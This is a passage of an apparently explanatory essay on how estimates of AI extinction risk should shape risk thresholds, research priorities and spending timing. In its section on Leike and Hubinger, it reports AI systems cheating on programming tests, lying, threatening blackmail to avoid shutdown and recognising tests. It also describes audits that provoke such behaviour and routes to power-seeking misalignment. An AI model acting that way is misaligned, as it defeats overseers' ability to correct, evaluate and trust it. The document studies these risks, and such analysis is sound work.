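In Growiec and Prettner's preferred estimate, the planner would accept a 0.28% risk of extinction. This assumes a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 1.5, where risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner would accept a risk of 45% if risk aversion were 1, but only about 0.001% if it were 2. Growiec and Prettner say that most published estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, but they warn that a measure of how individuals spread their consumption over time may not describe humanity's attitude to extinction.

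The low threshold also depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. When risk aversion is 1.5, the well-being from consumption C is:

u(C) = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum that keeps a person alive. However rich people become, u can't exceed 2. The published thresholds imply a value of about 47,000 for C today. At that level people already have 99.5% of all the well-being that consumption can provide, so even very rapid growth would add almost nothing. If today's consumption were 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a threshold of about 9%.

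The AI's effects besides raising incomes can matter even more. The August slides summarise an earlier paper in which Jones asked a similar question with growth of 10% a year. People with fairly high risk aversion would accept a 2% or lower risk of extinction for growth alone. If the AI also cured enough diseases to halve death rates, they would accept about 25%, because without it they may die of cancer instead. This reasoning treats extinction as a large number of individual deaths. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations is an additional harm should accept less risk.

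The person whose estimate falls from 20% to 2% should change her decision only if her limit lies between those figures. If her limit is 0.28%, she should oppose the technology at both estimates, and if it is 45%, she should support it at both. Growiec and Prettner compare building the AI now with never building it. They leave out the option of building it later, when it might be safer, which many people who oppose it now would prefer.

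They also estimate what the planner would pay if nobody could stop the technology. With risk aversion of 1, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Their formula gives about 19% for a 1% chance and 2% for a 0.1% chance. These figures assume that the payment removes the danger completely, whereas in Jones's model half of the danger remains however much people spend.

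A risk can therefore be unacceptable even when the best amount to spend on reducing it is zero. If a technology had a 5% chance of killing everyone and no research could lower that chance, the optimal research budget in Jones's model would be zero, but Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse to build the technology.

### Limits from nuclear power and industry

Safety regulators have dealt with both decisions for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published the best-known scheme in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and later extended it to other industries. Under this scheme, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is broadly acceptable and regulators seldom ask for further reductions. Between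 those levels, an operator may carry on only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

That phrase has a legal meaning that goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This test is stricter than cost-benefit analysis, which rejects a precaution if its cost exceeds its benefit. Shulman and Thornley's $1 trillion measure, with a benefit of $646 billion, fails the cost-benefit test. It would pass the *Edwards* test if "grossly disproportionate" meant a cost more than twice the benefit.

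American nuclear regulators use a relative limit. Under a 1986 policy, a reactor should increase nearby residents' risk of sudden accidental death by no more than 0.1%.

The tournament experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which would be well above the British limit for the public if that limit applied to existential risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which would be tolerable if nobody could reasonably reduce it further. Under these limits, the two groups would disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to impose the risk at all.

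But these limits cover one person's risk from one workplace and don't account for everyone dying at once. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that a site's chance of causing an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. As Ord and colleagues showed with particle colliders, no argument about a new technology is reliable enough to establish that the risk is so small, so a regulator who adopted this limit could never approve one.

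The other obstacle is that the risk is hard to measure. Nuclear engineers can calculate the chance of an accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, but there are no comparable records for AI causing extinction. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that AI companies state how much risk they consider too much, then use that limit to decide which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the capabilities, because testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon is more reliable than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. That seems sensible, although someone still has to judge how much risk each capability creates.

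### When a probability is small enough to ignore

Some philosophers think people should treat probabilities below a certain threshold as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that this holds however much is at stake. Otherwise, a stranger could take anyone's wallet by promising a large enough reward, as in Pascal's mugging. Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and observed that such men don't worry about dying that day.

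With a cut-off anywhere in that range, whether someone ignores a risk can depend arbitrarily on how she divides it up. Suppose a 1% risk of extinction consists of 10,000 different routes to disaster, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who applies Buffon's cut-off to each route separately would ignore them all, and with them the whole 1% risk. If she considered the routes together, she would take the risk seriously. She needs a reason to choose one grouping over the other, and the cut-off doesn't provide one.

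In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen concludes that the case for protecting future generations survives even if we ignore small probabilities. The small probability might be that of the catastrophe itself, of a future with vast numbers of people, or of one person's work making the difference. The last is the most likely to fall below a cut-off, but a government deciding on a whole programme has a much larger chance of changing the outcome.

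Gregory Lewis replies in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* that people sensibly guard against one-in-a-million accidents, such as plane crashes, all the time. Published estimates of existential risk are mostly much higher than that. Even the superforecasters' figure for AI is thousands of times higher, so anyone who dismisses it as too small to matter would, to be consistent, also have to reject airline safety checks.

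The table shows what each test implies for three estimates of the risk over the next ten years. The second column gives the most that removing the whole risk could be worth to the 330 million people in the United States, at $10 million per life and without discounting.

| Risk over ten years | Value of removing all of it | Jones's baseline budget | British limits for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
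| 1% | $33 trillion | 15.8% of GDP a year | 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit |
| 0.1% | $3.3 trillion | Nothing | 1 in 10,000 a year, at the limit |
| 1 in a million | $3.3 billion | Nothing | 1 in 10 million a year, broadly acceptable |

At a 1% risk, every test supports a large effort unless the work is nearly useless. At 0.1%, the tests give different results, and the decision depends on evidence about how effective the projects are. A programme that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth up to $330 billion to Americans, so good projects could still justify spending tens of billions of dollars, but Jones assumes in his baseline that no project is that effective.

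If the risk is one in a million, removing a tenth of it is worth at most $330 million to Americans. That could pay for research or monitoring but not for a national programme. Before cutting the budget that far, a government should allow for the chance that the argument behind the low estimate is mistaken. If that chance is one in a thousand, and a mistake would mean a 1% risk of disaster, the estimate rises to about 11 in a million. Checking the argument may therefore be the best use of the remaining money.

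## Choosing which work to do when disaster looks less likely

Someone whose risk estimate falls from, say, 20% to 2% may need to spend her remaining budget on different projects. A lower estimate often means that she now expects the problem to be easier, and some projects only help if it is hard.

### Work that can change the outcome

Suppose a dangerous technology might be easy, medium or hard to make safe. If it is easy, the work that companies would do anyway is enough. If it is medium, the chance of disaster is 50%, and good research can lower it. If it is hard, research fails and only a ban prevents disaster. A person who assigns these cases probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% should put the overall risk at 20% (half of the 20% plus all of the 10%).

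She can fund one of two projects. A research project would lower the chance of disaster in the medium scenario from 50% to 49%. A campaign for a ban would lower it in the hard scenario from 100% to 97%. Each project helps only in the scenario named. She multiplies a project's effect in its scenario by the probability of that scenario to find how far the project lowers the overall risk.

| Probability of easy, medium, hard | Overall risk | Research removes | Campaign removes |
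|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 20% | 0.20 points | 0.30 points |
| 97%, 2%, 1% | 2% | 0.02 points | 0.03 points |
| 96%, 4%, 0% | 2% | 0.04 points | Nothing |
| 98%, 0%, 2% | 2% | Nothing | 0.06 points |

The overall risk is 2% in each of the last three rows, but the best project differs. If the medium and hard scenarios have become less likely by the same proportion, both projects lose nine-tenths of their value and the campaign is still better. If she has ruled out the hard scenario, she should switch to research. If she has ruled out the medium one, research is worthless, because the problem will either get solved without it or be too hard for any researcher to solve.

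Research can become more valuable when a very high risk estimate falls. Someone who gives the three scenarios probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80% puts the overall risk at 87.5%. If she changes these to 20%, 60% and 20%, her estimate falls to 50%. The research project is then worth four times as much as before, and the campaign a quarter as much.

The AI company Anthropic planned its research around a similar division in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In its optimistic scenarios, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and the social effects of powerful AI. In its intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort could prevent it. In its pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so the useful work is to gather evidence of this and warn the world.

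A plan can also cover several scenarios at once. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher on how people could reach a good outcome in each of four possible futures. The post recommends planning first for the broadest branches because they are the most probable. This is a sensible way to avoid forgetting a scenario, but probability alone is a poor guide to where effort should go. In the table's second row, the easy scenario is 97% likely, yet neither project does any good there.

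Some choices don't depend on the level of risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The company can get more computing power for safety from either of the other two uses. In the model, taking it from customers lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe by 24 points, to 51%, and a 25% risk by 11 points, to 14%. The condition that determines which source is better to use is the same in both cases. A lower risk estimate shrinks the benefit of both options together, so it gives the company no reason to switch.

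### From hopeless to uncertain

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to people who thought disaster almost certain. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had measured small improvements to a nearly hopeless situation in units of "dignity". Karnofsky thought there was more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He had heard three main arguments that the situation was hopeless: AI might outgrow its supervisors too fast, capable AI might almost inevitably develop ambitious goals of its own, and a few hostile systems might defeat many friendly ones. He considered each plausible but less than 50% likely.

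He stressed that he didn't want anyone to relax. Extra effort does the most good when the outcome could go either way, as the formula p(1 − p) also implies.

He also thought the two outlooks favour different work. People who believe only a miracle can save humanity tend to focus on buying time and supporting brilliant researchers who might produce one. If the outcome is uncertain, many ordinary activities improve the odds. Karnofsky listed alignment research, standards for AI companies, better security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some people preferred the first outlook because it excused them from public relations and other work they disliked.

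He compared it to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. Smallpox eradication and other great successes probably looked messy up close too.

In a follow-up, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he favoured projects in which some success helps a little and a lot of success helps a lot, and which remain useful if other people neglect their part. His four categories were alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. Those two criteria are a good test for someone who doesn't know which scenario she is in. A project that does nothing unless five others succeed is a poor choice for her, even if the complete plan is excellent.

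Karnofsky later put the odds of things going well at about 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He also favoured safety measures that require so little sacrifice that rival companies would copy them. Requiring little sacrifice also makes such measures especially useful when few people are worried.

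The argument from uncertainty applies to someone whose estimate of the risk falls from 95% to 50%, because the outcome could then easily go either way. If her estimate falls to 2%, that is no longer true, and she needs a different reason to continue.

### Reasons to continue at a low estimate

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, which makes it close to an estimate of the risk without further alignment work. If alignment research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, it is about one-seventh as valuable under Dalrymple's new estimate as under his old one. Even a 5% risk means 400 million expected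 deaths among people alive today.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He expects each new system to be only a little more powerful than the last, so companies can notice their mistakes and recover. If he is right, the problem is easy and his decision makes sense. But his reasoning is about speculative research into keeping AI under control, so it is not a reason to stop guarding against people who use AI to make weapons.

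The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was similarly optimistic much earlier. In a 2019 interview with the research organisation AI Impacts, he said there was about a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention. An optimist can still have good reason to work on the remaining risk of about 10%, since in the earlier example of one person's career, a 10% risk was high enough for that person to prevent 80,000 expected deaths.

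Other researchers think the risk is low only if people try hard. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that the risk from misaligned AI could be as low as 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Transformer also quotes him as writing that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". Someone who adopts his 7% has to assume that the coordination will happen, and she may do more good by helping to achieve it than by adding another technical project.

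The computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks safe AI is possible, but he doubts companies will build it without regulation. He says they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. On his view, technical progress is a reason to move effort towards politics, because no rule yet makes companies use what researchers find.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four surveys and describes their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 1,321 answers,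 ranging from 0% to 100%. Across four versions of the question, the median was 5% or more, and between a third and a half of respondents gave over 10%, according to an AI Impacts summary quoted by the news site DailyAI.

About 70% of respondents thought safety research should get more priority than it did. If at most half of them put the risk above 10%, and similar people answered both questions, then at least a fifth put it at 10% or lower and still wanted more safety research. Many people evidently don't need a high estimate to favour more work, though these researchers may have been thinking of lesser harms as well as extinction, and they are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

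### What good results reveal about the hard scenarios

Much of the recent optimism comes from tests on existing AI systems. Two researchers at Anthropic have drawn different lessons from them.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he has never been more optimistic. He was nervous in early 2025 because some new systems, trained by large-scale trial and error, cheated on programming tests, lied, or threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. His team now measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving, for example by telling it that it will soon be switched off, and a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's September 2025 model did much better than its May models, and its November model did better still. A modest amount of new training data had reduced blackmail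 and similar behaviour to almost nothing.

A system might behave well only because it recognises the test. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had made one model more suspicious of tests. The model became less suspicious and also behaved better, so he thinks test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are mostly well behaved, but he thinks this reveals little about the hard scenarios. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. At the easier end, making AI safe is like making steam engines safe, and engineers can fix each fault as it appears. Further up, it is like the Apollo programme, and beyond that, like solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. People can still read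 what today's systems write and see when they misbehave. The hard part will begin when systems do things that no human can check, and Hubinger thinks nobody has reached it yet.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a person gives the easy, medium and hard scenarios probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tests on today's systems would go well 90% of the time in the easy scenario and 30% of the time in the medium one. They would also go well 90% of the time in the hard scenario, because the serious faults appear only in later systems. If the tests go well, the probabilities change to 80.8%, 7.7% and 11.5%. Her overall estimate of disaster falls from 20% to 15.4%, but the hard scenario becomes more likely. The research project loses more than half its value, while the campaign for a ban gains a little.

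The conclusion changes if the hard scenario would probably have produced bad results by now. If that scenario too had a 30% chance of good results, the same tests would lower her overall estimate to 8.3%, and the campaign would also lose more than half its value. Leike and Hubinger therefore disagree less about today's systems than about what dangerous systems would have looked like at this stage. Leike had expected large-scale trial-and-error training to cause more trouble than it did. Hubinger replies that companies have hardly begun the kind of training he fears most.

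In early 2024, Hubinger separately estimated the probability of three routes to catastrophic misalignment. He gave 5–10% to a system becoming misaligned simply from learning to predict text, and 10–15% to later training bringing out a hostile personality. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where gaining money and influence helps a system succeed. By late 2025 he had lowered only the text-prediction estimate, to 1–5%. This change removed most of the value of a project aimed at that danger but did not reduce the value of one aimed at long tasks.

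The disagreement also affects who should do the hard research. Leike thinks humans only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust, then let it work out how to control a superhuman system. This makes progress on today's systems more valuable, because those systems may soon do much of the research.

Hubinger supports that plan but also wants people to work on the hard problems themselves. An AI doing the research would have to be trustworthy, and making it trustworthy might require solving some of those problems first. People who had never worked on them could not judge its results, and a race between companies might leave it too little time. Hubinger favours methods for inspecting what happens inside a system, because a capable system can fake good behaviour more easily than it can hide what it is computing. He also wants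 researchers to deliberately build misaligned systems so that they can practise on dangers that haven't yet appeared naturally.

A reader of Leike's essay also objected that human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they think differently, while thousands of copies of one AI could all make the same subtle error. Leike reports little progress on tasks with no clear right answer, where such errors would be hardest to notice. This objection seems strong enough that anyone relying on automated research should also fund independent checks of it.

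*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable systems have also become better aligned, but argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. For instance, if a system fails half as often but people trust it with ten times as many important decisions, there will be five times as many serious failures.

### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

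If the problem turns out to be easy, humanity survives without much extra help, but the future could still be disappointing. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that people who want to do the most good should take this possibility about as seriously as extinction. He divides the value of the future into two factors:

value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing is how good the future will be if we avoid one, as a percentage of the best future people could realistically achieve. A future worth 10% is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of that best future and a 90% chance of a future with no value.

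MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which multiply to a total of 8%. Raising Surviving by one percentage point would add 0.1 points to the total (1% × 10%), while raising Flourishing by one point would add 0.8 (80% × 1%), eight times as much. Eliminating every existential risk this century would raise the total from 8% to 10%, and so would raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5%.

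Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement from the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay, prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. Surviving falls 20 points short of 100%, and Flourishing falls 90 points short. Removing 1% of each shortfall gives:

- Surviving: 0.2 points × 10% = 0.02 points
- Flourishing: 0.9 points × 80% = 0.72 points

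The gain from Flourishing is 36 times larger. In general, if S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the ratio of the gain from Flourishing to the gain from Surviving is S ÷ F for equal increases in points, and S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S) for equal proportional cuts. Both ratios equal 1 when S and F are the same, and they fall as existential risk rises. The table applies them to different levels of risk, and its last column assumes Flourishing is already 90%.

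| Existential risk this century | Equal points, F = 10% | Equal proportional cuts, F = 10% | Equal proportional cuts, F = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 441 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 20% | 8 | 36 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

For the person whose estimate falls from 20% to 2%, the proportional ratio rises from 36 to 441, almost entirely because removing a fixed fraction of the risk becomes one-tenth as valuable. Work on Flourishing becomes only 22.5% more valuable, because humanity is more likely to survive and benefit. If her work on survival instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, the ratio rises only from 8 to 9.8, and her new estimate gives her little reason to switch.

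The long-run dangers discussed in earlier sections matter less when choosing between the two kinds of work. The chance of surviving later centuries multiplies the value of both, whether or not the present is a time of perils. Forethought assumes that neither kind of work changes that chance, so the chance cancels out of the comparison.

The figure for Flourishing has a larger effect, and people disagree about it. MacAskill thinks that a flourishing future is a narrow target, and that a world much like ours without its worst flaws, full of happy and free people, might fall far short of the best future. Someone who would refuse to trade such a world for a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction values it at more than 90% of the best future. If she also expects such a world, the table's last column suits her better. At a 20% risk she should favour work on survival, and at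 2% she should favour work on Flourishing.

Forethought's estimates of the two factors give proportional ratios from 1.9 to 9,801. This range is too wide to settle anyone's priorities, though MacAskill reasonably concludes that better estimates would be valuable.

### Rescues in badly run worlds

Forethought adds that when people prevent a catastrophe, the world they save probably has other serious problems. Careful governments and companies would have kept the danger low, so a last-minute rescue suggests that the people in charge were neither careful nor well coordinated.

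In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one, so the overall risk is 20%. Flourishing is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, so it averages 10%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that she did it in the badly run world (38 ÷ 40). The expected Flourishing of the future she saved is therefore only 1.9%, and her work is worth about a fifth of what it would be worth if that future had the average Flourishing of 10%.

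The size of this correction depends on how the work lowers the risk. Forethought's calculation applies to work that removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds. Work that lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in both is equally likely to prevent disaster in either, so the average of 10% needs no adjustment. In the log-odds model, the expected Flourishing is about 2.4%, close to Forethought's result.

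In the example, if someone's estimate falls from 20% to 2% because she learns that her world is well run, her work on survival is still worth exactly as much as before. Removing a tenth of the risk in the badly run world would prevent 3.8 points of risk and save a future worth 1%. In the well-run world, it would prevent only 0.2 points but save a future worth 19%. The gain is 0.038 points of value in both cases. The match is exact only because of Forethought's numbers, but in general, news that makes disaster less likely may also make survival more valuable.

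Danger and Flourishing could also rise together. If AI programs can become vastly more efficient, the transition to powerful AI may be faster and more dangerous, but the same computers could then produce a much better future. Forethought thinks this effect is probably weaker than the one in its example, though it calls this debatable.

Human extinction may not reduce the value of the future to zero. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other species, intelligent life might evolve again while the Earth is habitable. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another civilisation would arise. Preventing such a pandemic would then save less of the long-term future than it seems to. An AI that took over and kept control might prevent another civilisation from arising, which is a reason to prioritise work on AI over work on pandemics, at least for someone who thinks mainly about the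 distant future. The chance of a later civilisation doesn't change how many people alive today would die.

### Whether work on Flourishing would succeed

MacAskill suggests preventing small groups of people from using AI to seize power, giving AI systems good values as well as making them obedient, and improving decisions about the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. He considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his view.

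Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. Most people don't want to die, so governments will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but hardly anyone is pushing for distant galaxies to be used well. If Flourishing is 36 times larger in scale and 10 times more neglected, work on it would be the better choice unless it was more than 360 times less tractable.

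That margin is less reliable than it looks, because the neglect may be a sign that progress is hard. It may be easier to persuade people to protect their own lives than to make them care about something they have never considered. Some people will resist. If AI systems deserved legal rights, for instance, companies and customers who profit from using them might oppose granting any.

Work on survival also gives a single organisation more to do on its own. A company can build bunkers, a foundation can pay for stockpiles of protective equipment, and a laboratory can study alignment. Rules for settling space, however, would need agreement among many countries. Several decisions of this kind may come so late that AI systems will do most of the thinking, which could make work done now irrelevant. New fields also take years to produce results, and Forethought thinks work on such decisions looks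 comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

Forethought replies that tractability usually varies less than scale or neglectedness. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable than usual would need about a thousand times the resources for 10% progress, and problems that hard tend to have a recognisable cause, such as a law of physics. Forethought also argues that if nobody has tried to solve a problem, some of it may be easy. This is a good argument for spending a little money to find out, but a weaker one for moving a large share of an established programme, because nobody has yet shown that work on Flourishing succeeds.

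### Existential risk as the only aim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would never accept a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for a better future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that the rule can lead to harmful decisions.

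Maxipok would be safe if all likely futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible, and nobody could bring about one in between. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom's main reason for it is that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually improve until they were nearly ideal. Forethought replies that a dictator who can never lose power might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so that he never has to change. Such a world could end up almost anywhere between terrible and excellent. The inhabitants of a freer world might also divide its resources among groups with different values, only some of which would use their share well.

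Another defence of Maxipok is that extinction is permanent, while the effects of laws and institutions fade. A constitution written today may have no effect in 10,000 years. Forethought accepts that most effects fade but thinks this century could be an exception, because advanced AI might allow a government or a set of values to last indefinitely. If Forethought is wrong, work on Flourishing loses most of its long-term value, and Maxipok is a good guide.

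Forethought illustrates the harm with a hypothetical choice about world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently reduce freedom and diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government. But if the future without it is worth 100 should humanity survive, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 (a 99% chance of 100), compared with a certain 95 for accepting it.

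The two options are equally good when the risk is 5%. At 20%, the expected value without the world government is 80, so the government is clearly better. At 2%, the expected value without it rises to 98, so humanity should accept the danger. A person whose estimate falls from 20% to 2% should therefore stop supporting the government, provided she is right that its costs would be permanent.

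## Deciding how urgent the work is

How urgent the work is depends on the probability of catastrophe, but also on when the danger comes, how long prevention takes and whether waiting would rule out some options. Engineers who need ten years to build a sea wall must start almost at once if the flood is due in eleven years. They can wait if it is due in sixty, and should build something else if it is due in five.

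### Total risk and yearly risk

A 5% risk over 3 years and a 5% risk over 80 years are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but the first leaves far less time. If the risk is the same every year:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)

This gives about 1.7% a year over 3 years and about 0.06% a year over 80. (For small risks, dividing the total by the number of years gives almost the same answer.)

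One of the three mistakes Thorstad identifies is confusing total risk with yearly risk. Suppose the total risk is 5%, spread evenly over the years of danger, and a new law halves the yearly risk for five years. If the danger lasts 3 years, the law removes about 2.5 percentage points. If it lasts 80 years, the law removes only about 0.16 points, and assuming that it halves the whole 5% would overstate its effect by a factor of sixteen.

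A yearly average can also mislead, because risk is rarely spread evenly over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%, which averages about 7.4% a month. But in his scenario the risk starts at about 0.5% a month, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Precautions that were ready by month 17 would come too late for most of it.

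### Less important but more urgent

Suppose a person puts the risk from some technology at 20% and thinks the danger is equally likely to come at any time in the next 50 years. She could start a three-year project that removes a thousandth of the risk if she finishes before the danger comes. After seeing new evidence, she lowers her estimate to 10% but concludes that the danger will come within ten years if it comes at all. The table shows how many expected deaths the project prevents among the eight billion people alive today.

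| Her view | If she starts now | If she starts in two years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, within 50 years | 1,504,000 | 1,440,000 | 64,000 |
| 10% risk, within 10 years | 560,000 | 400,000 | 160,000 |

The project is now worth little more than a third of what it was, but a two-year delay loses two and a half times as much value as before. The expected loss from waiting is the value of finishing in time, multiplied by the chance that the danger comes after the early finish but before the late one. That chance has risen from 4% to 20%.

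If she also has a second project that would prevent a million expected deaths whenever she did it, she should do the urgent project first and the more important one afterwards. If she only has time for one, she should choose the more important one.

### The case for waiting

The main reason to delay is that people will know more later about which work is needed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls the difficulty of seeing this in advance nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on AI safety might learn that another risk was larger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

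Other kinds of work are better done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to be done in stages, but he was least sure how much extra time this required.

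He therefore recommended a decade of mostly planning, training and recruitment, followed by decades with more specialist research. This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Someone who expects the danger in four years can't follow the same plan, because most of her recruits would arrive too late. According to Wiblin, Ord agreed in 2026 that work aimed at early dangers has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

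### Early dangers and late ones

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, estimated the value of preparing for each. He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In his first model, the value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is the product of three ratios:

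- how likely the early scenario is, compared with the late one
- how relevant today's work would be in the early scenario, compared with the late one
- how much total work the late problem will receive, compared with the early one

The third ratio matters because he assumes logarithmic returns, so an extra year of work does a tenth as much good on a problem that receives ten times as much work. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. It would still have been more valuable if the scenario's probability had been halved.

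Without diminishing returns, the third ratio would disappear and the answer would be 0.33, making late-scenario work three times as valuable as early-scenario work. The inputs were also very uncertain. Everyone's lowest figures give 0.12, and their highest give 153.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger. It replaces the second and third ratios with the ratio of past work on the late problem to past work on the early one, which had a median of 3. The result is 0.66, which slightly favours the late scenario. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

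He also suspected that people would neglect early dangers for fear of looking foolish. If a danger has a 1% chance of coming soon, 99 times out of 100 the people who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their time.

### How fast to spend a fund

Donors have a similar choice, because money they don't spend can grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single donor who can save money, pay for safety research or buy influence over AI developers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means human-level AI.) The donor starts with $4 billion, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% eventually. Research loses about 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value every 2.8 years. Influence also gets more expensive as competitors arrive, and Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought only 60%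 as much of it in 2022 as in 2015.

The model looks for the schedule that gives the best chance of AI going well. The table shows the average share of the fund that the donor should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date for AGI. (The ranges reflect slightly different figures in the text.)

| Difficulty of making AI safe | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
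| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year.

The bottom row changes most because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, as in the log-odds model. If the problem is hard, the donor has to pay for a lot of work to reach the steep part of the curve. She can save up for that if the deadline is late, but has to spend quickly if it is early. The timing of her spending also matters less when the deadline is distant. The best schedule beats spending a steady 4% a year by 39% when the problem is of medium difficulty and AGI is due by 2030, but by less than 2% when the problem is hard and AGI is due by 2050.

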